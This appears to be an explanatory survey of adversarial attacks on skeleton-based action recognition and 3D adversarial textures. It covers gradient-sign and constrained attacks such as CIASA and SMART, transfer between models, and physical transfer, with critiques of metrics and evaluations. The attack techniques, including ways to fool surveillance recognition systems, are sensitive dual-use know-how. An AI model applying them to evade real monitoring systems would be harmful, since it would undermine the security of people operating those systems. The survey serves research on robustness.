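# Carrying adversarial attacks from skeletons and 3D textures into video and physical scenes

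## The two recognition pipelines and what it means for an attack to transfer

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it but people still recognise it. The best-known examples are photographs with a faint pattern added to the pixels, where the attacker edits the model's input directly. Researchers compute other attacks at an earlier stage, on the joints of a moving human skeleton or the surface colours of a 3D object. To work outside a computer, these attacks must still fool the model after steps such as rendering, printing, filming or detecting joints in video. An attack that works on the original skeleton or 3D object may fail after those steps.

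### One step along the gradient

In 2014 an attack recipe appeared that needs only a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input as a list of numbers, y is its correct label, θ stands for the model's parameters, and J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each input number, the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. The sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative, so every input number moves by the same amount ε, the perturbation bound, in the direction that raises the loss.

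A toy model reads two numbers, a and b, and computes the score 2a − 3b. It classifies a positive score as "wave" and a negative one as "punch". The input (0.50, 0.30) scores +0.10, so it is classified as "wave". An attack can lower the score by decreasing a and increasing b. Changing each by ε = 0.05 gives (0.45, 0.35), which scores −0.15 and is classified as "punch". The other three ways to change both numbers by 0.05 give scores of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.35, all still "wave". A random change of the same size therefore fails three times out of four. With more coordinates, the gap between adversarial and random changes widens, because the adversarial changes all add up while the random ones mostly cancel. This is why any attack should be compared with a control condition, a non-adversarial change of similar size.

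The toy model is a logistic regression, and for that kind of model the gradient-sign step is exactly the most damaging change within the bound. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate went from 1.6% to 99%, with ε at a quarter of the pixel range. For a deep network the step only approximates the most damaging change, but it still fools the network. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it works because deep networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against that explanation. Real images and their gradient-sign versions lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the adversarial direction than along a random one. Many later attacks take a series of smaller steps and trim the result back inside the bound after each one. CIASA, the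 constrained skeleton attack introduced in *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (Liu, Akhtar and Mian, 2019), is one of these.

### From a filmed person to the name of an action

A camera films someone moving. A pose estimator, which is a model that recovers joint positions from ordinary video, turns each frame into a set of coordinates. A third program reads the resulting skeleton sequence and names the action. Written as a composition of functions, to be read from the inside out:

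label = f( P( C(a) ) )

where a is the movement the person performs, C the camera, P the pose estimator and f the recognition model. A depth sensor with its own joint tracking can stand in for C and P together.

The standard f in the attack literature is ST-GCN, from *Spatial Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (Yan, Xiong and Lin, 2018). It treats the skeleton sequence as a graph in which each joint in each frame is a node. Edges follow the bones within a frame and link each joint to itself in the next frame. Each layer recomputes a joint's features from the joint itself and the joints one bone away, over a window of nine frames. It uses separate weights for the joint itself, for neighbours nearer the body's centre and for neighbours further out. After nine layers, the network averages the features over all joints and frames into 256 numbers, and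 a classifier uses these to predict the action.

Yan and colleagues tested ST-GCN on two kinds of skeleton. For Kinetics, a collection of YouTube clips in 400 action classes, they used the pose estimator OpenPose to get 18 joints per person, each with two pixel coordinates and a confidence value. For NTU RGB+D, which was filmed in a laboratory, a Kinect depth sensor provided 25 joints per person in three dimensions. ST-GCN's top prediction was correct for 30.7% of the Kinetics clips. On NTU, it was correct 81.5% of the time for people it had not seen in training and 88.3% for a camera view it had not seen. A Kinetics clip enters the network as 300 frames of 18 joints for up to two people, or 21,600 coordinates, so small changes to many of them can add up.

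CIASA acts between P and f. It adds a perturbation ρ to the finished coordinates V = P(C(a)), so the model computes f(V + ρ). In a laboratory, an attacker can do this by editing a file. In an installed camera system, the coordinates exist only inside the system, and Liu and colleagues concede that they may be awkward for an attacker to reach. Someone standing in front of the camera controls only the movement a. That person needs another movement a′ for which P(C(a′)) is close to V + ρ, and the gradient calculation doesn't guarantee that such a movement exists or that a human body can perform it.

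### From a textured object to a label

The second pipeline starts from a 3D model with a texture map, the flat image of colours that wraps around its surface. A renderer turns the model into a picture, and an image classifier or object detector labels the picture:

label = g( R(t; s, c, l) )

with t for the texture, s for the shape, c for the camera position, l for the lighting, R for the renderer and g for the recognition model. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *MeshAdv*, and Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable 3D Adversarial Textures using End-to-end Optimization*, both set the problem up in essentially this form.

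The attacker changes t, but g reads only pixels. A differentiable renderer connects the two by computing how each texture colour affects each pixel. Multiplying this by the effect of each pixel on the loss gives a gradient for the texture. The attacker has less freedom than someone who edits pixels directly. As Xiao and colleagues point out, shape, texture and light all mix in the final image, so its pixels do not vary independently.

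For a real object the renderer drops out, and the expression becomes g( C( F(t) ) ), where F covers printing the texture and applying it to an object. For example, *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) optimised the texture map of a clothing model pixel by pixel through a 3D rendering pipeline, and the texture then had to be made into physical clothing. Attackers commonly prepare for the change from rendered to physical objects by averaging over many simulated views and lighting conditions during optimisation, a technique called expectation over transformation.

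A texture attack enters the pipeline before the camera, so it has to remain effective through image capture and all later processing. A skeleton attack computed on joint coordinates enters just before the model, so carrying it into the world means working backwards through a pose estimator to find a movement or video that produces the desired joints.

### Four gaps

An attack transfers if it was computed in one setting and still works in another. The setting can change in at least four ways, each of which alters a different part of the expressions above.

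1. Another model. The tester replaces f or g and keeps the same perturbed skeleton file or the same rendered images.
2. Another data type. A perturbation computed on joint coordinates has to work as video, which puts rendering and pose estimation between the attack and the model.
3. Another renderer. The tester replaces R with a program that computes shading, shadows or reflections differently.
4. Printed or performed reality. Ink, cloth or a human body takes the place of the digital object, and a lens takes the place of the virtual camera.

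Success across one of these gaps is not evidence of success across another. Xiao and colleagues ran an unusually well-controlled test of the third gap. They computed attacks through one renderer, where nearly all of them succeeded, then rendered the same objects with Mitsuba, a photorealistic renderer, keeping the classifier, camera and lighting settings the same. The success rate for causing any wrong answer fell to about 60%, and attacks that aimed for a particular wrong answer barely transferred. These attacks changed the objects' shapes rather than their textures, so the 60% figure should not be applied to textures. Since the classifier stayed the same, testing the attacks on other classifiers would not have predicted the drop.

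Pestana and colleagues tested their textures on 18 classifiers, using 1,008 images made from six textures, eight views and 21 backgrounds. This is a broad test of the first gap but does not test the fourth, because the images are renderings. Liu and colleagues tried their skeletons on a second recognition model and, separately, sent 240 sequences through rendered video. They used a different mode of the attack for each test, so the first result cannot substitute for the second. *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (2023) correctly treats other models, other renderers and 3D-printed objects as separate tests.

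The fourth gap combines several smaller ones. Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, give several reasons why digital attacks usually fail in front of a camera: printing loses fine detail, lighting changes, bodies bend and turn, and a surveillance system may have several cameras with different lenses and angles. They also describe a 2016 experiment in which Kurakin and colleagues printed images with small adversarial perturbations, photographed them with a phone, and found that a large fraction still fooled the classifier. However, photographing a flat print with a phone is a much easier test for an attack than filming a shirt on someone walking past.

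### What the attacker knows and wants

The gradient-sign formula requires the model's parameters, and an attacker who has them has white-box access. "Black-box" covers every other case, which is so broad that it helps to separate four situations.

With transfer only, the attacker computes the attack on a surrogate model and sends the finished result to the target model without testing it there first. With queries that return scores, the attacker can submit inputs and see how confident the model is. In the toy example, this is nearly as useful as having the gradient, because raising a by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, which gives the slope of 2. If the queries return only labels, the model answers "wave" both before and after the same change, so the attacker has to search for the point where the label changes. With no access at all, the attacker does not know which model is running, cannot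 query it and never learns whether the attack worked. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks that use differentiable rendering, classifies papers only as white-box, black-box or both, so readers have to check the individual papers for the finer distinction.

"Black-box" can also refer to parts of the pipeline other than the classifier. Xiao and colleagues describe a black-box attack in which the renderer, including its camera and lighting, is hidden, but the attacker still has access to the classifier. Each function in the pipeline can be open or closed separately, so a claim about access should specify which ones were open.

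Whether an attack succeeds also depends on its goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one chosen wrong label. The formula for a targeted attack uses the loss for the chosen label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. In the two-label toy model the two goals are the same, because there is only one wrong label. NTU RGB+D has 60 action classes, so an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 59 wrong labels and a targeted attack with only one.

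### Three measures of the same result

Fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes or, for a targeted attack, the share that receive the attacker's chosen label. Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that the model still labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a paper's own criterion for success. A common-sense criterion counts only the inputs that the model labeled correctly before the attack. The table below uses that criterion and shows the results for 100 invented clips in an untargeted attack on a model that initially labeled 60 of them correctly.

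| Model's answer before and after | Clips | Counts towards fooling rate | Counts towards accuracy under attack | Counts towards attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then wrong | 45 | yes | no | yes |
| Right both times | 15 | no | yes | no |
| Wrong, then right | 5 | yes | yes | left out |
| Wrong, then a different wrong answer | 15 | yes | no | left out |
| Same wrong answer both times | 20 | no | no | left out |
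| Result | 100 | 65 of 100 = 65% | 20 of 100 = 20% | 45 of 60 = 75% |

The fooling rate even credits the attack with five clips that it corrected by accident.

The gap between the figures depends mostly on how accurate the model was before the attack. Liu and colleagues computed perturbations on ST-GCN and tested them on 2s-AGCN, a graph network that also uses bone directions and learns its own links between joints. Its accuracy fell from 95.1% to 11.8%, with a fooling rate of 88.4%. If all three numbers describe the same clips, the success rate on originally correct clips must be between 88% and 90%, so the choice of measure hardly matters here. It matters a great deal on Kinetics, where ST-GCN misclassifies roughly seven in ten clips before any attack, because a fooling rate over the whole test set includes any of those clips whose label changes from one wrong answer to another or to the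 right one. Xiao and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only camera and lighting settings under which the classifier was always right.

*Tex3D* (2026) attacks models that steer a robot from camera images and instructions. These models do not output a label, so *Tex3D* measures how often the robot fails its task. On one group of simulated tasks, the control model OpenVLA failed 15.6% of the time with ordinary objects, 24.6% with random noise on their surfaces, and 95.8% with the full untargeted attack. Some of the failures under attack would have happened anyway, so the attack itself accounts for about 71 percentage points, measured against the random-noise control.

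## Perturbing a skeleton sequence so that it still moves like a person

A gradient step adjusts the joint coordinates in each frame without keeping them consistent with each other. It can push the left wrist up in one frame and down in the next, which makes the skeleton twitch, or move the wrist without the elbow, which changes the length of the forearm. Small errors can go unnoticed in the pixels of a photograph, but a skeleton has only about 25 joints and people are quick to notice odd movement. Most of the work in a skeleton attack therefore goes into keeping the movement plausible, and the published attacks differ mainly in how they do it.

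### The three terms of CIASA's loss

CIASA needs a skeleton sequence, white-box access to ST-GCN and a wrong label for it to aim at. It changes the joint coordinates step by step to lower this loss:

L = L_pred + λ(L_smooth + L_adv)

L_pred is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that ST-GCN gives to the chosen label, so it falls from 6.9 at a probability of 0.1% to 0.01 at 99%. Liu and colleagues always targeted the label that ST-GCN rated least likely, which makes the task as hard as possible. They set λ, the weight of the other two terms, to 10.

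L_smooth penalises acceleration. For a joint at position v(t) in frame t, the acceleration is v(t+1) + v(t−1) − 2v(t), which is zero if the joint moves in a straight line at constant speed. The printed formula adds up these accelerations with their signs, which can't be right because positive and negative values cancel. Suppose one coordinate of a wrist jitters through 0.300, 0.292, 0.300, 0.292 and 0.300. Its accelerations are +0.016, −0.016 and +0.016, which add up to 0.016, although their magnitudes add up to 0.048. However long the sequence, the signed sum is just the last frame-to-frame step minus the first, so a wrist could shake through the whole clip with almost no penalty. The sum can also be negative, so minimising it would reward acceleration in the negative direction. Liu and colleagues must mean a magnitude, either absolute or squared. Their pictures of one sequence with and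 without the term show smoother movement with it, which fits that reading.

L_adv comes from a discriminator, a small second network that learns during the attack to tell original poses from perturbed ones. Its input is a matrix of the cosines of the angles between every pair of major bones in one frame, excluding fingers and toes. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means an original pose, and the attack changes the skeleton to bring this number closer to 1. The original poses come from other clips, so the discriminator compares the perturbed pose with human poses in general, not with the pose under attack. The cosines don't change with bone length or when the whole body tilts, so the discriminator can detect a strangely bent knee but not a shin that is too long or a body leaning so far that it would fall over.

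The printed algorithm has a second slip. It adds the attack's term to the discriminator's terms and minimises the total over both the attack and the discriminator at once. For a perturbed skeleton with discriminator output D, that gives (D − 1)² + D², which is lowest at D = 0.5. The attack would then converge on poses that the discriminator cannot classify. Anyone who reimplements CIASA should keep the two losses separate, as Liu and colleagues do in their equations.

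### One iteration on an arm

Each iteration takes a gradient step, clips the result to the perturbation bound ε, and then realigns the skeleton to its original bone lengths. The optimiser is Adam, which adapts the step size for each coordinate. Its first step moves every coordinate by almost exactly the learning rate, here 0.01, whatever the size of its gradient.

In an invented two-dimensional example, an arm has its shoulder fixed at (0, 0), an upper arm 0.300 long and a forearm 0.250 long. The loss falls if the elbow moves right and up and the wrist moves left and up. The bound is 0.008, one of the values that Liu and colleagues tested.

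| Stage | Elbow | Wrist | Upper arm | Forearm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.300, 0.000) | (0.300, 0.250) | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| After the gradient step | (0.310, 0.010) | (0.290, 0.260) | 0.310 | 0.251 |
| After clipping | (0.308, 0.008) | (0.292, 0.258) | 0.308 | 0.251 |
| After resetting the upper arm | (0.300, 0.008) | (0.284, 0.258) | 0.300 | 0.251 |
| After resetting the forearm | (0.300, 0.008) | (0.284, 0.257) | 0.300 | 0.250 |

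Realignment starts at the body's root joint and works outwards. For each bone, it keeps the new direction, restores the old length by moving the outer joint, and applies the same shift to every joint further out. In the example, the elbow loses all its movement along the upper arm and keeps only the sideways part. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition*, object that CIASA's realignment may corrupt the perturbation just learned in the gradient step.

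The wrist ends up 0.016 to the left of where it started, twice the bound, because the elbow's correction shifts it on top of its own movement. The next iteration will clip it again, but the printed algorithm realigns after clipping, so the finished skeleton can exceed ε. A tester who needs the true size of a perturbation should measure it on the output file.

### Three modes and their results

In the basic mode, every joint has the same bound. The table gives Liu and colleagues' targeted fooling rates. "Cross-subject" and "cross-view" refer to the two ST-GCN models trained for NTU, one tested on new people and the other on a new camera view.

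| ε | NTU cross-subject | NTU cross-view | Kinetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 89.4% | 78.2% | 82.5% |
| 0.006 | 96.6% | 85.5% | 92.5% |
| 0.008 | 98.7% | 93.3% | 96.5% |
| 0.010 | 99.2% | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| 0.012 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

For comparison, the untargeted one-step gradient-sign attack needed ε = 0.02 to keep its fooling rate above 90% on all three. ST-GCN's poor accuracy on Kinetics barely inflates the last column, because the attack still has to move a misclassified clip to the least likely of 400 labels. An attacker who can edit the skeleton file and read the model's parameters can make ST-GCN output nearly any label. The perturbations that transferred to 2s-AGCN were also the ones at ε = 0.012.

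The localized mode changes only some of the joints. Liu and colleagues divided the NTU skeleton into four sets of roughly equal size and attacked one set at a time with ε = 0.04, trying to force the least likely label on each sequence. The cross-subject fooling rates for the four sets were 90.8%, 93.3%, 61.3% and 83.3%, and the cross-view rates were 85.2%, 91.7%, 60.0% and 81.7%. They attribute the higher rates for the first two sets to the many NTU actions that happen mainly in the upper body.

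The advanced mode gives each joint its own bound, with more freedom further from the trunk. In the published example, the attack may change only the legs, and the bounds are 0.01 at the hips, 0.05 at the knees, 0.15 at the ankles and 0.25 at the feet. ST-GCN labels the resulting "cheer up" sequence as "kicking" with 96.1% confidence. Liu and colleagues accept that the leg movement is visible but argue that it is "semantically" imperceptible, because people watching someone cheer look at the arms. They also intend this mode for attacks that a person could imitate in front of a camera, and they used it for their rendered videos.

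That argument needs evidence from viewers, and Liu and colleagues didn't collect any. If someone cheers while their feet swing about, viewers might also describe it as kicking, in which case the model's label would not be wrong. They also give no fooling rate for the advanced mode on skeleton files, only the one example.

### What the bounds are in centimetres

Liu and colleagues give no unit for ε. They describe 0.02 as one twentieth of the average skeleton height, which would be 8.5 cm for a person 1.70 m tall. If NTU coordinates are in metres, 0.02 is 2 cm, which is one twentieth of the height only if the average skeleton is 40 cm tall.

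The dataset papers don't specify a unit for the joint coordinates where they list the recorded data. *NTU RGB+D* (2016) gives camera heights and distances in metres, and *NTU RGB+D 120* (2019), on the extended dataset, gives depth in millimetres, but both describe the joints only as three-dimensional locations. The table therefore shows both readings, metres and millimetres.

| Bound | Where it applies | If coordinates are in metres | If 0.02 is a twentieth of 1.70 m |
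|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | smallest bound in basic mode | 0.4 cm | 1.7 cm |
| 0.012 | largest bound in basic mode | 1.2 cm | 5.1 cm |
| 0.04 | localized mode, four sets | 4 cm | 17 cm |
| 0.01 | advanced mode, hips | 1 cm | 4.3 cm |
| 0.05 | advanced mode, knees | 5 cm | 21 cm |
| 0.15 | advanced mode, ankles | 15 cm | 64 cm |
| 0.25 | advanced mode, feet | 25 cm | 106 cm |

The unit seems more likely to be metres. A bound of 106 cm on a foot is longer than most people's legs, so it would barely limit the perturbation. Liu and colleagues also call the perturbation at 0.02 hard to perceive, which is easier to believe of 2 cm than of 8.5 cm. Measuring an adult's forearm in the data would settle the matter, since a length of about 0.25 means metres.

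Under either reading, the bound limits each coordinate separately, so a joint that uses its full allowance in all three directions moves 1.73 times the bound, or about 2.1 cm if ε = 0.012 is in metres. Neither conversion applies to Kinetics, whose coordinates are positions in an image.

### Limits on bones, angles and speed

Zheng and colleagues added limits to the optimisation to keep the body plausible. Each bone's length may change by about 1–3%, to allow for measurement errors already in the data. Each joint angle may change by 0.1–0.2 radians (roughly 6–12 degrees), and each joint's speed by no more than about 10%.

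Computing an angle exactly requires the arccosine, whose gradient grows without limit as a limb straightens. Zheng and colleagues instead use an upper estimate, dividing each joint's displacement by the length of its bone and adding up the results. A wrist that moves 1 cm at the end of a 25 cm forearm contributes 0.04 radians, or 2.3 degrees.

The optimisation method, ADMM, gives each limit a multiplier that sets how heavily the attack is penalised for exceeding it. After every round, the multiplier rises in proportion to the excess. If a bone has changed by 5% when 2% is allowed, the excess is 0.03, and with the penalty weight β at 1 the multiplier rises by 0.03. Early in the run, the attack finds skeletons that fool the model but break the limits badly. The multipliers then rise until fixing the skeleton matters more than fooling the model by a wider margin. The process settles after about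 200 inner steps and needs no separate realignment step.

With β = 1, the untargeted attack succeeded every time on NTU against two recognition models, 2s-AGCN and the convolutional network HCN. Bone lengths changed by 1.5–1.9% on average and joint angles by no more than about 6 degrees. Targeted attacks on HCN also succeeded at least 99.7% of the time, with bone lengths changing by just over 3%. Raising β to 10 enforced the limits more strictly, and the targeted success rate on HCN fell to 22.3% for cross-view and 26.9% for cross-subject. The near-perfect targeted rate on HCN therefore depended on allowing small violations of those limits. A success rate from this kind of attack means little without the measured violations, which Zheng and colleagues also report.

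They also ran the Carlini and Wagner attack, an image attack that looks for the smallest overall change. In the untargeted cross-view test on HCN, it changed the coordinates less in total than the constrained attack did, with a distance of 0.278 against 0.330. Yet it distorted the body more, changing bone lengths by 4.67% instead of 1.92% and kinetic energy by 13% instead of 1.65%.

Zheng and colleagues call their skeletons imperceptible and reproducible. They support the first claim with these measurements and some pictures, but they did not run a study of viewers. Nobody performed the movements to test whether they are reproducible.

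### Matching the original movement

Even without the sign error, CIASA's smoothness term penalises natural movement, because it penalises all acceleration. At 30 frames a second, gravity alone gives a jumping body an acceleration of 1.1 cm per frame per frame, about the same as that produced by displacing a wrist half a centimetre in a single frame. The term therefore flattens the jump as well as removing the twitch in the wrist.

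SMART avoids this by comparing the perturbed acceleration with the original acceleration. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, published the first version in the same period as CIASA, which they described as noticeable. The later version is Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack*. Its perceptual loss is

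L_p = 0.3 · (0.6 · position difference + 0.4 · acceleration difference) + 0.7 · bone-length difference

where each difference is squared and compares the perturbed sequence with the original. SMART has no hard bound. The optimiser weighs this loss against the goal of fooling the model. Wang and colleagues tried derivatives up to the fourth and found that including velocity as well as position and acceleration constrained the motion too tightly, while the fourth derivative brought only small gains.

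Across five recognition models, the untargeted attack succeeded on average 98.8% of the time on HDM05 and 96.7% on MHAD, two motion-capture datasets, and 97.9% on NTU. These rates count only attacks on motions that the model had recognised correctly. With a randomly chosen target label, the averages fell to 80.2%, 71.6% and 89.7%.

Wang and colleagues then did what the other early attacks had left out and showed the results to people. They recruited 41 participants for three studies:

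- Participants watched an attacked motion and chose between its true label and the model's wrong one. In 93.3% of trials the attack had not changed the action that people saw.
- Participants compared pairs of attacked motions and chose the more natural one. They preferred the full SMART loss to versions with some of its terms removed.
- Participants saw the original next to a second motion and said whether the second had been altered. For attacked motions, they missed the change 81.9% of the time.

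The third test is demanding, since participants knew which motion was the original. Wang and colleagues repeated it on HDM05 with CIASA, adjusted to fool the models about as often as SMART did. On ST-GCN, 90% of attacked motions passed unnoticed for both attacks. On 2s-AGCN, the rate was 80.8% for SMART and 49.3% for CIASA. On HRNN, a recurrent network, both did badly, at 42.2% and 32.2%. SMART's inventors ran this comparison, and they used only 30 motions from each attack per experiment. Still, it suggests that an attack's visibility depends heavily on the model under attack, and that CIASA is hardest to notice on the model it was designed for.

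### Changing only the lengths of bones

CIASA holds bone lengths fixed and changes almost everything else. Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto (2021), in *Adversarial Bone Length Attack on Action Recognition*, changed only the bone lengths. They gave each bone one scale factor for the whole clip and rebuilt the skeleton outwards from the base of the spine. Every bone keeps its direction in every frame, so the joint angles and timing don't change. The attacker chooses about 30 numbers, compared with thousands in CIASA.

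Here ε is a proportion of each bone's length, so its values cannot be compared with CIASA's. At ε = 0.1, a 25 cm forearm may become anything from 22.5 to 27.5 cm long. On NTU, the untargeted attack succeeded against ST-GCN in just over 10% of attempts at ε = 0.1, just over 20% at 0.2 and more than half at 0.5. On the much smaller HDM05, against an ST-GCN model trained on that dataset, it succeeded in over 70% at 0.1 and over 90% at 0.2. Changing long bones near the base of the spine had the most effect. Training on attacked skeletons made the models more robust to the attack and, unusually, more accurate on ordinary data.

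Tanaka and colleagues also measured the effect of stopping an attack at the first wrong answer. On HDM05 at ε = 0.1, ST-GCN's average confidence in its wrong answers was 51.3% with early stopping and 74.6% when the attack ran for all 50 steps. Both count as successes, but the early-stopped attacks are probably much more likely to fail when later processing disturbs the skeleton, so a tester should ask when an attack stopped.

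Tanaka and colleagues suggest that an attacker might use clothing or an artificial arm extension to change the apparent length of a bone, without having to perform a precise sequence of movements. They tested the attack on skeleton data.

### Staying close to learned human motion

Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, argue that all these methods leave visible noise, and that noisy datasets have hidden it. They think the noise arises because each attack compares the altered motion only with its original. Natural motions are sparse, so a motion can be very close to a natural one and still be unnatural. The classifier's gradient makes this worse because it points towards another label whether or not real movements lie in that direction.

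Their attack uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic motion for a given label. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. Add the same amount of noise to the original motion and to the altered copy.
2. Run one denoising step on each, using the true label for the original and a random wrong label for the copy.
3. Shift the copy by the difference between the two results.
4. Run the classifier on the copy and stop if its label has changed.

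The attack sees only the classifier's answer. A stricter version, which queries the classifier only once at the end, still succeeded 97.5% of the time on 100STYLE, a clean motion-capture dataset.

Chang and colleagues measure naturalness by averaging the fourth derivative of joint position over time, and treat lower values as more natural. They justify this on the grounds that muscle activation is smooth. The measure is very sensitive to jitter. Displacing a joint by 1 cm in one frame changes the second difference (the acceleration) in that frame by 2 cm and the fourth difference by 6 cm. The printed formula repeats CIASA's mistake. It uses signed derivatives, which cancel over time, but Chang and colleagues must also have meant to use magnitudes.

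The table shows averages over four classifiers for 100STYLE and HDM05, and the single set of results given for NTU. All the classifiers used randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the input.

| Dataset | Success: Chang | Success: SMART | Naturalness score: Chang | Naturalness score: SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100STYLE | 100% | 34.2% | 16.4 | 111.3 |
| HDM05 | 99.8% | 72.9% | 184.5 | 991.5 |
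| NTU | 100% | 67.6% | 395.8 | 403.9 |

SMART's low success rates are partly due to the defence. When Chang and colleagues let SMART average its gradients over the random noise, its success rate against one 100STYLE classifier rose from 42.7% to 81.0%, but visible quality fell, with the naturalness score worsening from 97.7 to 341.4.

The advantage in naturalness is large on clean data but almost vanishes on NTU, where a plain iterated gradient-sign attack scored 399.0. Chang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the recordings. Their tables don't include the score of unaltered motions as a control, so readers can't tell how close to natural a score of 16.4 is.

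In the user study by Chang and colleagues, volunteers looked at batches of motions with the same label, some original and some attacked, and picked out those they suspected. Chang and colleagues report that volunteers noticed their attacked motions least, but do not say how many took part. The diffusion model steers each motion towards another label, so it could in principle turn a punch into a wave, and the classifier's new label would then be correct. The study design's one strength is that a wave would stand out among a batch of punches. Asking viewers to name the action, as Wang and colleagues did, would have tested directly whether it had changed.

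### How each constraint fails in view

A bound on coordinates is easy to state and to compare between attacks, but it is a poor measure of how natural the motion looks. Wang and colleagues found that SMART moved joints further on average than an attack that minimised only displacement, yet viewers preferred SMART. When a bound is the only constraint, joints shake and the spine bends into a zigzag. The 2019 version of SMART gave spinal joints extra weight because jitter there was especially noticeable.

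Acceleration terms have the best support from viewers. In the naturalness study, adding one to a plain displacement penalty moved the penalty up the ranking, while adding only a bone-length term moved it down. A term that pulls acceleration towards zero can make a jump or kick less forceful. A speed limit like that of Zheng and colleagues restricts how fast a joint moves but not its direction, so a hand could still tremble from side to side at a normal speed.

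Fixed bone lengths keep limbs from stretching or shrinking but do not by themselves make a pose believable. Liu and colleagues show this with one sequence in which CIASA attacks the legs. Without spatial constraints, the leg bones change length at random. With realignment alone, the lengths are nearly right but the legs are in unnatural positions. Adding the discriminator makes the poses realistic. All three versions fooled ST-GCN, so the constraints were there to make the motion look realistic to viewers. An attack that alters bone lengths keeps the movement natural but makes the body lopsided. At ε = 0.5, one forearm could be three times as long as the other.

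Learned models of pose or motion catch errors that nobody thought to write a rule for. Wang and colleagues object that a discriminator like CIASA's makes a motion plausible without keeping it close to the original, so the change is visible when the two play side by side. That matters less for a guard watching a monitor, who has no original to compare, than for a researcher who does. The diffusion attack has no explicit rule for feet or bones, so its motions sometimes have errors in both. Against one 100STYLE classifier, SkateFormer, the feet slid more and bone lengths varied more than in SMART's motions.

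Noisy recordings can hide all of these failures. Wang and colleagues left NTU out of their user studies because its original skeletons already jitter, and left out Kinetics because viewers could not tell perturbations from its tracking errors. CIASA achieved its fooling rates of over 99% on those two datasets.

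## Attacking skeleton recognition models without their gradients

CIASA, SMART and the other gradient-based attacks need the target model's parameters, which the operator of a recognition system is unlikely to share. An attacker without them can transfer an attack from a surrogate model or use the labels that the target model returns, though a few attacks need neither a surrogate nor those labels.

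### Transfer from a surrogate model

The CIASA perturbations that Liu and colleagues computed on ST-GCN with ε = 0.012 cut 2s-AGCN's accuracy on NTU's cross-view split from 95.1% to 11.8%, with a fooling rate of 88.4%. When they tested the network's two streams separately, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 13.5% for the stream that uses joint positions and from 93.2% to 6.8% for the one that uses bone directions. The bone stream may have lost more accuracy because a small shift in a joint can substantially change the direction of a short bone. For example, moving one end of a 5 cm bone sideways by 1 cm turns it by 11 degrees.

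The 88.4% must count any changed label, not just changes to the label CIASA targeted. After the attack, 88.2% of the answers were wrong, and nearly all hits on the target label would be among those wrong answers. The result is therefore evidence of untargeted transfer, even though CIASA is a targeted attack.

Later tests were much less encouraging. In *BASAR*, Diao, Shao and colleagues (2021) computed untargeted SMART attacks on HRNN and 2s-AGCN and tried them on ST-GCN, MS-G3D and SGN. MS-G3D is a graph network that also uses bones, and SGN receives the type of each joint along with its position.

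| Surrogate | Target model | Success on HDM05 | Success on NTU |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRNN | ST-GCN | 66.9% | 89.3% |
| 2s-AGCN | ST-GCN | 86.1% | 12.9% |
| HRNN | MS-G3D | 86.9% | 99.3% |
| 2s-AGCN | MS-G3D | 88.7% | 3.1% |
| HRNN | SGN | 89.3% | 98.3% |
| 2s-AGCN | SGN | 0.4% | 97.8% |

The same attack, transferred from 2s-AGCN to SGN, almost always fails on one dataset and almost always works on the other. HRNN looks like the better surrogate, but viewers also noticed SMART's attacks on HRNN most often, so these attacks may transfer well simply because they are large. Comparing them with random changes of the same size would have tested this. When SMART had to make the model output a chosen label, its best result was 30.3%, and most were below 4%.

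In *TASAR*, Diao, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a larger benchmark in which every attack ran for 200 steps and could change no coordinate by more than 0.01. The table averages the success rates of untargeted attacks over four surrogates and two datasets, NTU and its 120-class extension, leaving out attacks on the surrogate itself.

| Attack | Average transfer success |
|---|---|
| CIASA | 10.9% |
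| SMART | 12.1% |
| Iterated gradient sign | 19.3% |
| MIG, an image attack | 27.4% |
| TASAR | 35.5% |

CIASA and SMART, the two attacks designed to keep a skeleton natural, transfer worst, presumably because keeping it natural uses up part of the allowed change. These results also lack a control with random changes, so it isn't clear how much of the 10.9% is due to the attack.

### One strong pair and a weak average

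The benchmark also contradicts CIASA's original result on the same pair of models. In the benchmark, CIASA attacks computed on ST-GCN fooled 2s-AGCN 3.4% of the time, compared with 88.4% in the original test. The bounds of 0.010 and 0.012 are too close to explain the gap unless the coordinates are on different scales. The scales might differ because Diao and colleagues converted their data to a common format. They also cut every clip to 60 frames.

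The attacks also had different goals. The original attack aimed for the label that ST-GCN rated least likely, which should push a skeleton well past the decision boundary, the point where the model's label changes. The benchmark's attacks needed only some wrong label, so they may leave a skeleton barely past one model's boundary and still short of another's. Rerunning the test with one setting changed at a time would show which difference matters.

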